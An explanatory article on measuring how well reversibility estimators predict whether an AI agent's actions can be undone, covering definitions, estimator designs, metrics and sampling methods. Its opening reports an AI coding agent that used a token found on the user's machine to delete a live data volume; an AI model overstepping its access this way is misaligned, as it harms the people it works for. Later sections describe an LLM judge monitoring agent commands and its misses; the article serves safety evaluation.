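# Validating reversibility estimators when irreversible outcomes cannot be observed

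## What a reversibility estimator predicts and how it can be wrong

A reversibility estimator is any rule, model or registry that predicts, before an AI agent takes an action, whether anyone will be able to undo it. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that runs commands, edits files, sends messages and operates other companies' software. Most agent actions are easy to undo, but some are not. Developers use estimators to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which should wait for a person. Validating an estimator means measuring how often its predictions are right and in which direction they are wrong.

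A deletion at PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms, shows what the prediction involves. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, an AI coding agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment (a practice copy of the live system) when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, a disk rented from the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent one `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a volume that held live data.

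At that moment, an estimator has to predict whether anybody could get the volume back after deletion. The text of the command is not enough to determine this. Railway's dashboard held every deletion for 48 hours so that users could cancel it, but the same deletion sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and had no undo. Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API that week, so an identical request would then have had an undo. PocketOS's founder said that the latest backups were in the deleted volume and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

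### Degree of reversibility

The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. A *state* is a description of the relevant part of the world at one moment, such as which volumes exist and what they hold. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a next state that sometimes depends partly on chance. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent will choose each available action in each state.

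Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action *a* in a state *s* as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to *s* within *K* steps:

$$\varphi_K(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\; p_\pi\big(s \in \{s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+K}\} \,\big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big)$$

Here π stands for a policy and "sup" for the highest value that any policy can reach or approach. The *K* steps include the action itself, which leaves *K* − 1 for recovery. Removing the limit on steps gives the overall degree φ(*s*, *a*). Grinsztajn and colleagues call an action reversible if this degree is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Many actions fall between these values when outcomes depend on chance, but none do when every action has one certain result.

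Suppose a volume exists in state A and is gone in state B. Deleting it moves the world from A to B. In B, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try a restore, which works half the time. The best policy is to try the restore at every step. With *K* = 2, there is time for one try, and the degree of reversibility is 0.5. With *K* = 3, there is time for two tries, and the degree is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. With *K* = 5, it is about 0.94. With no limit on *K*, it is 1, so the deletion counts as reversible, although a person with time for one try has only a 50% chance of restoring the volume. Without the restore action, the degree is 0 for every *K*.

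If the agent in B follows a fixed policy of trying a restore at one step in ten and otherwise waiting, its chance of getting back to A is 5% per step. Within *K* = 3, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10, compared with 0.75 under the best policy, even though the volume and the restore function are the same. Grinsztajn and colleagues define this policy-dependent degree of reversibility separately. The gap between the two numbers is a common source of error, because an estimator that learns from an agent's history has data only on what that agent tended to do. Someone deciding whether to allow a deletion wants to know what a determined effort could recover.

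### Kinds of estimator

Some estimators learn reversibility from the order of states. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a dropped glass, which is always whole before it is broken, and a dropped rubber ball, which is up, then down, then up again. The method takes pairs of moments from recorded runs, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to tell which came first, so nobody has to label anything. Where the network is very confident of the order, the method treats the change as irreversible. The learned score is roughly the chance that the old state follows the new one when both occur, and it is provably at least half the policy-dependent degree of reversibility. If an exact score is 0.05, the chance of return is therefore at most 0.10, but only for the policy that produced the data. Ruling out a return in *K* steps under every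 policy requires an agent that takes each action with at least some probability ρ, and a score below ρ^*K*/2. With ρ = 0.05 and *K* = 3, that threshold is about 0.00006, far finer than a trained network can be expected to resolve.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that an agent with fixed habits may never revisit a state it could easily reach, in which case the network wrongly rates leaving that state as irreversible. They replace the network with a running average, for each state and action, of whether the agent returned within *K* steps. This is simpler and lets the developer choose the horizon, but it has the same problem, because the average still falls when an agent could have returned but didn't.

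*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier on states that a person has labelled reversible or irreversible. The states come from simulated robots that can push an object off the table and then cannot retrieve it. Every state after the first irreversible one in a run is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the turning point in a run of 100,000 steps by asking the person about 17 questions. However, one wrong answer mislabels a whole stretch of the run.

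**Some estimators derive reversibility from declared inverse actions.** *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an inverse as an action that returns the world to its state before the original action; deleting a file is the inverse of creating it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a person declare, for each tool the agent can call, what undoes it and whether it does so exactly, under some condition, or at a loss such as a cancellation fee. Before a call runs, the program looks for a chain of inverses, gives it the score of its lowest-scoring inverse on a scale from 0 to 1, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.80. A partial remedy declared with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and passes. That score is based on the person's judgement, not on observed frequencies. The program doesn't test the chain either, so a wrong declaration produces a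 wrong prediction.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) looks up each call in a registry that assigns 536 tools on 20 servers to five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). A call the registry does not recognise gets R4, so gaps in the registry produce false alarms rather than misses. For some tools, the class also depends on the details of the call, which helps because a tool's name alone is a poor guide to reversibility. For example, when Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved text draft, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

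**Judged by a language model.** In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model acts as a judge. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes this check as aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work, the judge also receives the repository's current status, because that determines how much work the command would destroy. The judge must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but misread the user's consent. Validating the judge's reversibility estimates therefore requires scoring its decisions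 about authorisation separately.

### Four results and four measures

Any estimator that flags some actions and passes others can produce four results. It can correctly flag an irreversible action, miss an irreversible action, raise a false alarm over a reversible action, or correctly let a reversible action through. After a miss, a company may lose three months of bookings. One false alarm does little harm, but many are harmful because people stop reading them. In an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, human reviewers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

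The table below counts the four results for an invented estimator and 10,000 actions. It uses a *base rate*, the share of all the agent's actions that are irreversible, of 0.8%. This figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which Claude judged 0.8% of a sample of real tool calls to be irreversible.

| | Irreversible | Reversible | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
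| Flagged | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of irreversible actions that the estimator flags, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of reversible actions that it wrongly flags, here 240 of 9,920, or 2.4%. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are irreversible, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Instead of recall, some authors report the false-negative rate, the share of irreversible actions that the estimator misses, here 20 of 80, or 25%.

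Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is misleading here. This estimator is right 9,740 times in 10,000 (97.4%), but one that never flags anything would be right 9,920 times (99.2%) while missing every irreversible case.

Precision also depends as much on the agent's work as on the estimator. If recall stays at 75% and the false alarm rate at 2.4%, but 8% of the agent's actions are irreversible, the estimator flags 600 irreversible actions and about 223 reversible ones in every 10,000. Precision rises from 20% to 73%. Precision measured on a test set where half the actions are irreversible therefore predicts very little about precision in ordinary use.

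*Calibration* applies to estimators that give probabilities, and is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If an estimator is well calibrated, about 20% of the actions it gives a 20% chance of being irreversible are irreversible. If the estimator in the table gave each of its 300 flagged actions a probability of 20%, it was well calibrated on them, since 60 turned out irreversible. If it gave each of them 90%, its flags, recall and precision would be the same, but its probabilities would be far too high. Calibration also doesn't measure how well an estimator distinguishes irreversible actions from reversible ones. An estimator that gives every action a probability of 0.8% is perfectly calibrated on this table, even though it gives a volume deletion the same probability as a file read.

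### Three obstacles to filling in the table

Irreversible actions are rare, which makes recall the hardest metric to measure, because it is calculated only from those actions. They are rare even in simple artificial settings. Ferret puts their share at about 1% in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. When Anthropic first tested its judge, it had 10,000 ordinary tool calls but only 52 real dangerous actions, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to notice and label it. The judge missed 17% of the dangerous actions, or about nine, and a single additional miss would have raised that rate by about two percentage points. The false alarm rate of 0.4% was calculated from the much larger sample of 10,000 ordinary calls. Calibration is also hard to measure at high probabilities, because an estimator might assign a probability of 90%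 to only a handful of actions a month.

Testers use substitutes because taking irreversible actions on purpose to get more test cases would do the damage the estimator is meant to prevent. The recall they measure is therefore recall on the substitutes. The same judge missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, a third of its miss rate on the real cases, though part of that gap may come from the different kind of action. Precision is hard to measure because an estimator in service usually blocks what it flags, and a blocked action has no outcome to check. Kang and colleagues logged 1,745 blocked decisions but could not say how many of the blocks were mistaken, because nobody had independently labelled them. Blocking also makes calibration harder to check, since the blocked actions are the ones with the highest stated probabilities.

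Labels are expensive even for actions that ran, because only someone who knows the system can judge whether a change could have been undone. In the table, a reviewer would read 485 unflagged actions for each miss found. A team short of money will label only the 300 flagged actions, which lets it calculate precision and closely approximate the false alarm rate, but not estimate recall.

Hasty labels can be worse than missing ones. If a hurried reviewer wrongly marks 1% of the reversible actions as irreversible and makes no other mistake, that adds 99 false cases to the 80 real ones. The estimator correctly classifies nearly all of the 99 as reversible, so its measured recall drops from 75% to about 35%, while its measured false alarm rate stays at 2.4%. Careful reviewers can make this mistake too. One who labelled the PocketOS deletion before Railway recovered the data would have had good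 reason to mark it irreversible.

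## Deciding what counts as irreversible

When labelling an action as reversible or irreversible, a successful recovery attempt is much stronger evidence than a failed one. In the PocketOS case, Railway's one successful recovery outweighed the founder's failure to find a recent copy.

The imbalance arises because the degree of reversibility, as Grinsztajn and colleagues define it, depends on all possible policies, while a recovery attempt tries only one. If the attempt works, the degree is above zero, and it is exactly 1 if every action has only one possible result. If the attempt fails, an untried policy might still work. Repeating the attempt only helps to rule out bad luck. A restore that works half the time fails five times in a row in about 3% of cases, so five straight failures are good evidence that the restore works less than half the time. They are not evidence about whether a different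 backup would work, or whether an engineer with access to the physical disks could recover the data.

A successful undo is also limited evidence, because it covers only one action in one state. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented undo for a Git commit restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit, but not after a commit made during a pending merge. A label should therefore specify both the action and the state.

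### Proving that no recovery exists

Proving that an action is irreversible means ruling out every possible recovery, which is possible only in a model that lists every relevant fact and every available action. Automated planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, uses such models. A state is a set of facts, such as "volume 7 exists", and each action has preconditions and effects. To check whether an action can be undone, a planning program starts from the state after the action and searches for a sequence that leads back to the state before it. If the search covers every reachable state without finding the earlier one, the action is irreversible in that model.

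Planning programs can have bugs, so their answers need checking. Anyone can check a recovery plan by running it, but it is harder to check a program's conclusion that no plan exists. For that case, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, propose a certificate that a separate program can verify. The certificate is a set of states that contains the starting state, does not contain the goal, and has no action leading out of it. In Sokoban, for example, a box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. The set of all states with the box on that wall therefore rules out any goal that needs the box elsewhere, without a check of each sequence of moves. In one experiment, their planner found 212 tasks unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them. The checker confirmed 123 of these certificates within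 its time and memory limits.

The search can take a very long time, because a model with only 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) showed that deciding reversibility is as hard as planning when the recovery may take any number of steps. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the size of the model's description. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

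*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) separates two meanings of "can be undone" when outcomes depend on chance. Recovery may be guaranteed, or it may only be possible. If a failed restore leaves the backup intact, recovery is guaranteed because the user can keep trying until it works. If a failed restore destroys the backup, recovery is only possible. Deciding whether recovery is possible is still PSPACE-complete, but deciding whether it is guaranteed is EXPTIME-complete, so any method needs exponential time on some models.

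Real tools also work on any number of files or volumes. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues) studies action templates such as "delete volume X". If the modeller may describe the states of interest with any sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), no program can correctly decide in every case whether an action is reversible. With a fixed list of objects, a program can always decide this, but it may need an exponential amount of memory.

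The problem's complexity drops back to PSPACE if one fixed sequence must undo the action from every state. Such a sequence exists only if the action and its undo involve only facts that the action's preconditions fix. Setting a server's size to "large" without checking its old size fails this test, because small and medium servers both end up large and no single sequence can return each to its old size. An administrator who wrote down the old size can still undo the change.

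The worst cases don't always arise in practice. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) modelled the operations administrators use to manage cloud resources. Their check either formally guarantees that an administrator can undo any sequence of the operations concerned or identifies which operations prevent this and why. Daum, Torralba and colleagues later reanalysed the model, which covers 35 Amazon operations, in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. No operation had more than 22 relevant facts, which gives at most about four million combinations. Their planner classified every operation correctly in about 15 seconds in total.

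However, an inaccurate model can make these proofs wrong. One version of the cloud model lacked the rule that a stopped server has no network address attached. Weber and colleagues' checker therefore included impossible states in which a stopped server had one, and wrongly classed starting a server as irreversible. Leaving actions out of the model can cause the same error. In Daum and colleagues' model, resources can be changed only through the API. A similar model of Railway's API would have led to a proof that the PocketOS deletion was irreversible. That was true for anyone limited to the API, but Railway itself could undo the deletion.

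Even with a perfect model, a planner can fail to determine whether an action is reversible. Daum and colleagues ran a similar check on standard planning puzzles, allowing ten minutes per run, and their planner reached no answer for any of the Tetris moves they tested.

### What a deadline does to labels

Sorstkins and colleagues avoid exhaustive search by setting a deadline. After each action, their program stores the old state and a deadline *K* steps ahead. If the agent returns to that state in time, the label *y* is 1, and if the deadline passes first, it is 0. Each label then updates their running average, Φ:

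$$\Phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi + \alpha y$$

Here α is small (0.01 in the main experiments). If the agent's behaviour is stable and it visits the state often enough, Φ settles at the probability that the agent returns within *K* steps.

A label of 0 can mean "could not return" or only "did not return". In one of the test games, a taxi heading for a passenger could turn round after an ordinary move but has no reason to, so a reversible move can be labelled 0.

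The choice of *K* also changes the labels. In Cliff Walking, a game in which the agent walks past a cliff, Sorstkins and colleagues report that *K* = 1 misses genuine reversals, while *K* = 4 or 6 wrongly treats detours at the cliff edge as reversible. They chose *K* = 2 because the agent performed best with it, which is a sensible way to tune a training method but doesn't show that the labels are right.

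Labels like these can give the worse estimator a higher score. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are truly irreversible, and it happens to return in time after 900 of the other 990. The deadline rule labels the remaining 100 actions irreversible. A perfect estimator flags only the 10, so its measured recall is 10%. An estimator that has only learned the agent's habits flags all 100 and gets a perfect score.

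Deadlines belong in the definition because, for example, a company may need its data back by Monday. An action is irreversible within that deadline only if no available policy could restore the data in time, regardless of what the agent actually did.

### Setting the recovery boundary

Before anyone labels an action reversible or irreversible, they need a *recovery boundary*, a stated list of what has to be restored, by whom and by when. For the PocketOS deletion, the label could depend on who is allowed to help with the recovery.

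Waghmare and Sufi are strict on this point. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the prior state exists and is accessible.
2. The principal, meaning the person or program whose permissions are being assessed, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log that contains the old value of a setting can meet the first requirement, but it isn't enough if the agent lacks permission to change the setting back.

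The boundary also has to specify what counts as part of the state, because even a successful undo usually changes timestamps and logs. In their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi compared the branch's latest commit, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They left out timestamps and Git's log of where the branch had previously pointed.

Other people's later work complicates the definition further. Suppose an agent rewrites one paragraph of a shared document, and a colleague then improves another. Restoring the saved copy brings back the exact prior state, which satisfies the formal definition, but it also deletes the colleague's work, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed with test files. Most people would want to remove only the agent's edit, but that produces a document that never existed before, so it does not formally count as a return. For shared systems, a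 better target is the state that would exist now if the agent had not acted.

Time limits matter because some recovery options, such as Railway's 48-hour hold on deletions, expire. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where Weber worked, proposed a similar safeguard for cloud operations that have no undo, in which a "pseudo-do" operation stands in for the real one until the administrator issues a "commit" command. Such a deletion is reversible before the commit and may be irreversible a second later, so the definition of irreversibility has to specify when the time limit starts. It also has to limit money and staff time, since almost any recovery becomes impractical if it requires enough of either.

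Another choice is whether to count compensation as reversal. Daum and colleagues call an action rectifiable if someone can always reach a state at least as good as the old one, even if it isn't identical. In their cloud model, creating an autoscaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) is rectifiable but not undoable. In business, compensation often leaves someone slightly worse off, as when a hotel keeps a cancellation fee. This can still count as recovery if the boundary was set in advance to allow for the loss.

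Researchers disagree most clearly about information that outsiders have seen. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a salary list. The stricter rule is better for reference labels because a correction does not restore the prior state in either case. However, Waghmare and Sufi apply a looser rule to incidental notifications. If changing a record automatically sends an alert, they classify the action by whether the record can be restored, and they acknowledge that this distinction needs clearer guidance.

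### From five classes to a yes-or-no label

Waghmare and Sufi combine their choices in five classes. An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them.

| Class | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within the declared boundary |
| R1 | Restorable | The action meets all three requirements for exact restoration |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost |
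| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; this class also includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate |

Recall and precision require a yes-or-no label, so a validator has to choose a cutoff on this scale. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 115 of the 536 tools (21%) are in R4. Counting R3 as irreversible too raises the number to 154 (29%), and adding R2 raises it to 172 (32%). R3 is the hardest class to place because it includes both recoveries that may never succeed and changes to access rights that an administrator could reverse in a minute.

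None of these classes measures severity. In Cliff Walking, the agent loses 100 points for a fall and 1 for an ordinary step. A fall also returns the agent to the start, but it can walk back to where it was standing. If the state is the agent's position and not its score, the fall is severe but reversible.

Authorisation is also separate from reversibility. If a company tells its agent to email a price list to 5,000 customers, the agent has permission to do something irreversible. Reviewers should record reversibility, danger and authorisation separately. If they mark every alarming or forbidden action as irreversible, an estimator that detects danger or missing permission will appear to predict reversibility.

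### A label with three answers

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a failed recovery from a proof that recovery is impossible. A label with three possible values is more useful: *recovered*, *not recovered within the stated effort*, and *no route exists, for a stated reason*. The table below applies these labels to three invented cases. The first is a force-push, a Git command that overwrites a shared branch with the sender's version and drops any commits missing from that version.

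| Action | Recovery boundary | Answer | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's force-push drops three commits that a colleague made on the hosting company's website | Anyone may help; the commits must be back on the branch within an hour, with later work intact | Not recovered within the stated effort | The team searched its four local copies; nobody contacted the hosting company |
| An agent emails a salary list to a supplier | Anyone may help; the supplier must no longer know the salaries; no time limit | No route exists | The supplier has read the list and replied with a question about it |
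| An agent pays $200 for the wrong hotel room, and the hotel refunds the payment less a $6 fee | Company staff may act; at least $190 must be back within 14 days | Recovered | The bank statement shows a refund of $194 |

A different boundary can change the payment's label. If the company required the full $200 back and the contract made the fee non-refundable, the label would be "no route exists". A refund may also leave other effects in place. If the payment had revealed a confidential trip to the hotel, and the boundary included keeping the trip secret, returning the money would not be enough.

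For the third answer, the stated reason must hold for everyone who is allowed to help. "The API has no undelete command" is sufficient if only the API's users may try to undo the deletion, but not if the provider's staff may. A good reason, like the certificates of Eriksson and colleagues, identifies something that no permitted action can change, such as the fact that the supplier has read the list.

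For scoring, "recovered" counts as reversible and "no route exists" as irreversible. The middle answer counts as unresolved, because treating it as irreversible would repeat the mistake of the deadline labels. That answer may also change later, since the hosting company could still have the missing commits. Reviewers should therefore date each label and list what they tried, so that someone else can continue the search.

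## Choosing which actions to label and how many

Careful labeling takes time, so a validator can label only a small share of an agent's actions. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the base rate, the share of actions that are irreversible. A rough estimate of recall takes a few hundred labels if one action in ten is irreversible, and a few thousand if one in a hundred is.

### Estimating the base rate

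The best available figure is still Anthropic's 0.8%, which describes individual tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. The tables and charts published with it use a random sample of 998,481 calls, and 0.8% of that is about 8,000. This count is based on Claude's classifications rather than observed outcomes. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept its staff from inspecting the calls themselves.

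Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic could not tell whether a financial trade went through, for example, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample also counts calls rather than deployments, so a coding agent that edits files all day weighs more than an agent that sends one invoice. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. An agent that answers customers' emails could take irreversible actions at a far higher rate, especially since Anthropic's example of one is an email to a customer. Zhai and colleagues draw a looser boundary, under which that email would be compensable.

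Small errors by the classifier would also move the figure a long way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Recall and the false alarm rate here are those of Claude, the classifier that produced the figure. The table shows what a reported rate of 0.8% would mean under some invented error rates.

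| Classifier's false alarm rate | Classifier's recall | True base rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.34% |
| 0.8% | 90% | 0% |

False alarms matter so much because there are about 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one. A classifier that mislabels one reversible action in 125 would label 0.8% of an agent's actions irreversible even if the agent never did anything irreversible.

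Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from cases that people have labelled, which works well when errors are common. But to measure a false alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 19,000 reversible actions.

Low recall causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that checked transaction agents' work and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate. If the judge flags nothing, the correction cannot help, because there are no reported cases to scale up.

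The share of irreversible tools in a registry can differ greatly from the share of irreversible calls an agent makes. In the registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled, 21% of tools are in the irreversible class, but an agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends. A team should therefore estimate the base rate of irreversible calls from its own agent's logs and use 0.8% only for planning, as the calculations below do.

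### Why a random sample finds too few

The simplest plan is to label 1,000 actions chosen at random. At a base rate of 0.8%, about eight of them would be irreversible, though anywhere from 3 to 14 would be unsurprising. The other 990 or so labels help measure the false alarm rate but not recall.

The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for an estimator that flags about 88% of the irreversible actions in the sample. A method for computing 95% intervals should give an interval that contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples.

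| Irreversible actions labelled | Flagged | Measured recall | 95% interval | Random labels needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 47% to 99.7% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 44 | 88% | 76% to 95% | 6,250 |
| 300 | 264 | 88% | 84% to 91% | 37,500 |

With eight cases, the validator cannot tell an estimator that misses half of all irreversible actions from one that misses almost none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general relation. For recall *R*, base rate ε and a desired margin of error *w*, the number of random labels *N* grows as

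$$N \propto \frac{R(1-R)}{w^2\,\varepsilon}$$

Estimating recall takes four times as many labels if the margin of error is halved, and ten times as many if the base rate is ten times lower. To measure a recall of 88% to within five percentage points, a validator needs about 20,000 random labels at a base rate of 0.8% and about 200,000 at 0.08%. Estimating accuracy takes far fewer labels, partly because its sample-size formula does not include the base rate.

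An estimator with a measured recall of 100% may still miss some irreversible actions. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* irreversible actions is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses among 300 irreversible actions, the miss rate could still be as high as 1%. With 50, it could be 6%. The rule overstates this upper limit for very small samples, but even the exact calculation for eight irreversible actions gives 31%. The *n* in the rule is the number of irreversible actions, not the number of labels. If a team labels 1,000 random actions and finds no misses, but only eight of the actions are irreversible, it has shown that recall is probably above 69%, not above 99.7%.

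### Sampling by score

A validator can find irreversible actions with less labeling by first dividing the actions according to whether the estimator flagged them. Suppose an agent has taken 1,000,000 actions and the estimator flagged 20,000. Reviewers would label a random sample of the 20,000 flagged actions and another of the 980,000 unflagged ones, then scale each sample's results up to the size of its group.

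| Group | Actions | Labelled | Irreversible in sample | Estimated irreversible in group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 7,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 980 |

Estimated recall is 7,000 out of 7,980, or about 88%. The 3,000 labeled actions included 352 irreversible ones, compared with about 24 in a simple random sample of the same size.

The estimate is much less precise than you would expect from 352 cases, because only two of them are misses. The 95% interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from about 0.012% to 0.36%, which means between 120 and 3,500 missed actions in the whole unflagged group. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 66% to 98%. Uncertainty about the flagged group matters far less, because the interval for 350 in 1,000 is 32% to 38%, and that range changes recall only from 87% to 89%.

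A single label can noticeably change estimated recall, which would be 83% if reviewers had found three misses and 93% if they had found one. Even if they had found none, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 1,470 misses, so recall could still be as low as 83%. An unresolved label can change the estimate just as much. If reviewers could not settle three more of the 2,000 unflagged actions, counting those as irreversible would lower recall to 74%. The most direct remedy is to label more unflagged actions. With 20,000 labels and 20 misses, the interval for recall would narrow to between 82% and 92%.

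Reviewers can also use scores to divide the unflagged group. Suppose 80,000 of these actions scored just below the cutoff and 1% of them are irreversible, while the other 900,000 scored very low and 0.02% of them are. If reviewers use 1,500 of their 2,000 labels near the cutoff, they will find about 15 misses there, enough to estimate fairly well how many that group contains.

The validator will probably find no misses with the 500 labels left for the low scores. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or 5,400 misses among the 900,000 actions, so recall could be as low as 53%. Labelling near the cutoff finds more misses but gives weaker evidence about confident mistakes, so it is a good plan only if the validator has some other reason to trust the low scores.

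### Verification bias

Many teams have labels only for actions that the estimator flagged, because people reviewed only those. Measured recall is then 100%, no matter how many irreversible actions the estimator missed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study will overestimate recall (called sensitivity in medicine) if it gives the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive.

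The recall estimate is still biased if the validator labels a few unflagged actions but then pools all the labels. In the example above, the estimator flagged 350 of the 352 irreversible actions that reviewers found, a pooled recall of 99.4%. The true recall is probably nearer 88%, because reviewers labelled one in 20 flagged actions but only one in 490 unflagged actions.

The standard correction comes from Begg and Greenes. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, the method takes the proportions observed among verified patients and uses them to calculate the expected numbers among unverified ones. For an estimator with two outputs, the correction is

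$$\text{recall}=\frac{F a}{F a+U b}$$

where *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged actions, and *a* and *b* are the irreversible shares of the labelled actions in each group. Scaling up the two groups in the earlier table was the same calculation.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of a cancer screening study with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a recall of 50 out of 55, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy scales the 50 cancers up to about 67 and the 5 up to 50, which lowers recall to 57%.

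The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds no information about misses. Cronin and Vickers also show that corrected recall is unstable when there are few misses. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers, corrected recall would be 77%; with one, it would be 87%. A real study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no misses, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that one miss would have reduced this to 70%. They then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive test. After correction, the 95% intervals for an overall accuracy score contained the true value only 77% of the time.

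The correction is also valid only if, within each group, the choice of which actions to label does not depend on whether they were irreversible. Reviewers of agent logs can easily break this condition. If they look at an unflagged action only after a customer complains, irreversible actions are overrepresented among the unflagged labels, and corrected recall is too low. If they skip actions on systems that no longer exist, they may leave out the worst deletions, making corrected recall too high. Choosing the unflagged actions with a random number generator solves the first problem. It solves the second only if reviewers keep every chosen action in the sample and record the ones they cannot settle as unresolved.

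Flagged and unflagged actions also need the same standard of evidence. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans received the definitive test, and the researchers relied on a different standard for the other 74. The equivalent mistake here would be to attempt a real recovery for each flagged action but only glance at the logs for the rest. This would probably overlook some of the estimator's misses and inflate recall again.

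### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the validator gives each action its own chance of selection, with higher chances for actions whose labels are likely to be informative, and weights each label by the inverse of that chance. For example, an action with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten actions if it is selected.

Weights matter even in small reviews when some classes are sampled more heavily than others. To check their registry, Waghmare and Sufi sampled 150 tools by class, including 34 of the 333 labelled R0 (no effect) and all 31 labelled R1 (restorable). An estimate for the whole registry should therefore count each sampled R0 tool about ten times as much as each R1 tool.

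Marchant and Rubinstein derive the selection chances that give the most precise estimate. For recall, their general formula reduces to

$$q(x)\;\propto\;|f(x)-R|\,\sqrt{p(x)}$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the chance of selecting action *x*, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the estimator flagged it and 0 if not, *R* is recall, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the action is irreversible. If recall is 88%, the first factor is 0.12 for flagged actions and 0.88 for unflagged ones. With the numbers in the earlier example, the formula assigns about 95% of the labels to the unflagged group, but 2,850 labels spread evenly over that group would find only about three misses. Greatly reducing the number of labels requires using *p*(*x*) to identify the unflagged actions that are most likely to be irreversible.

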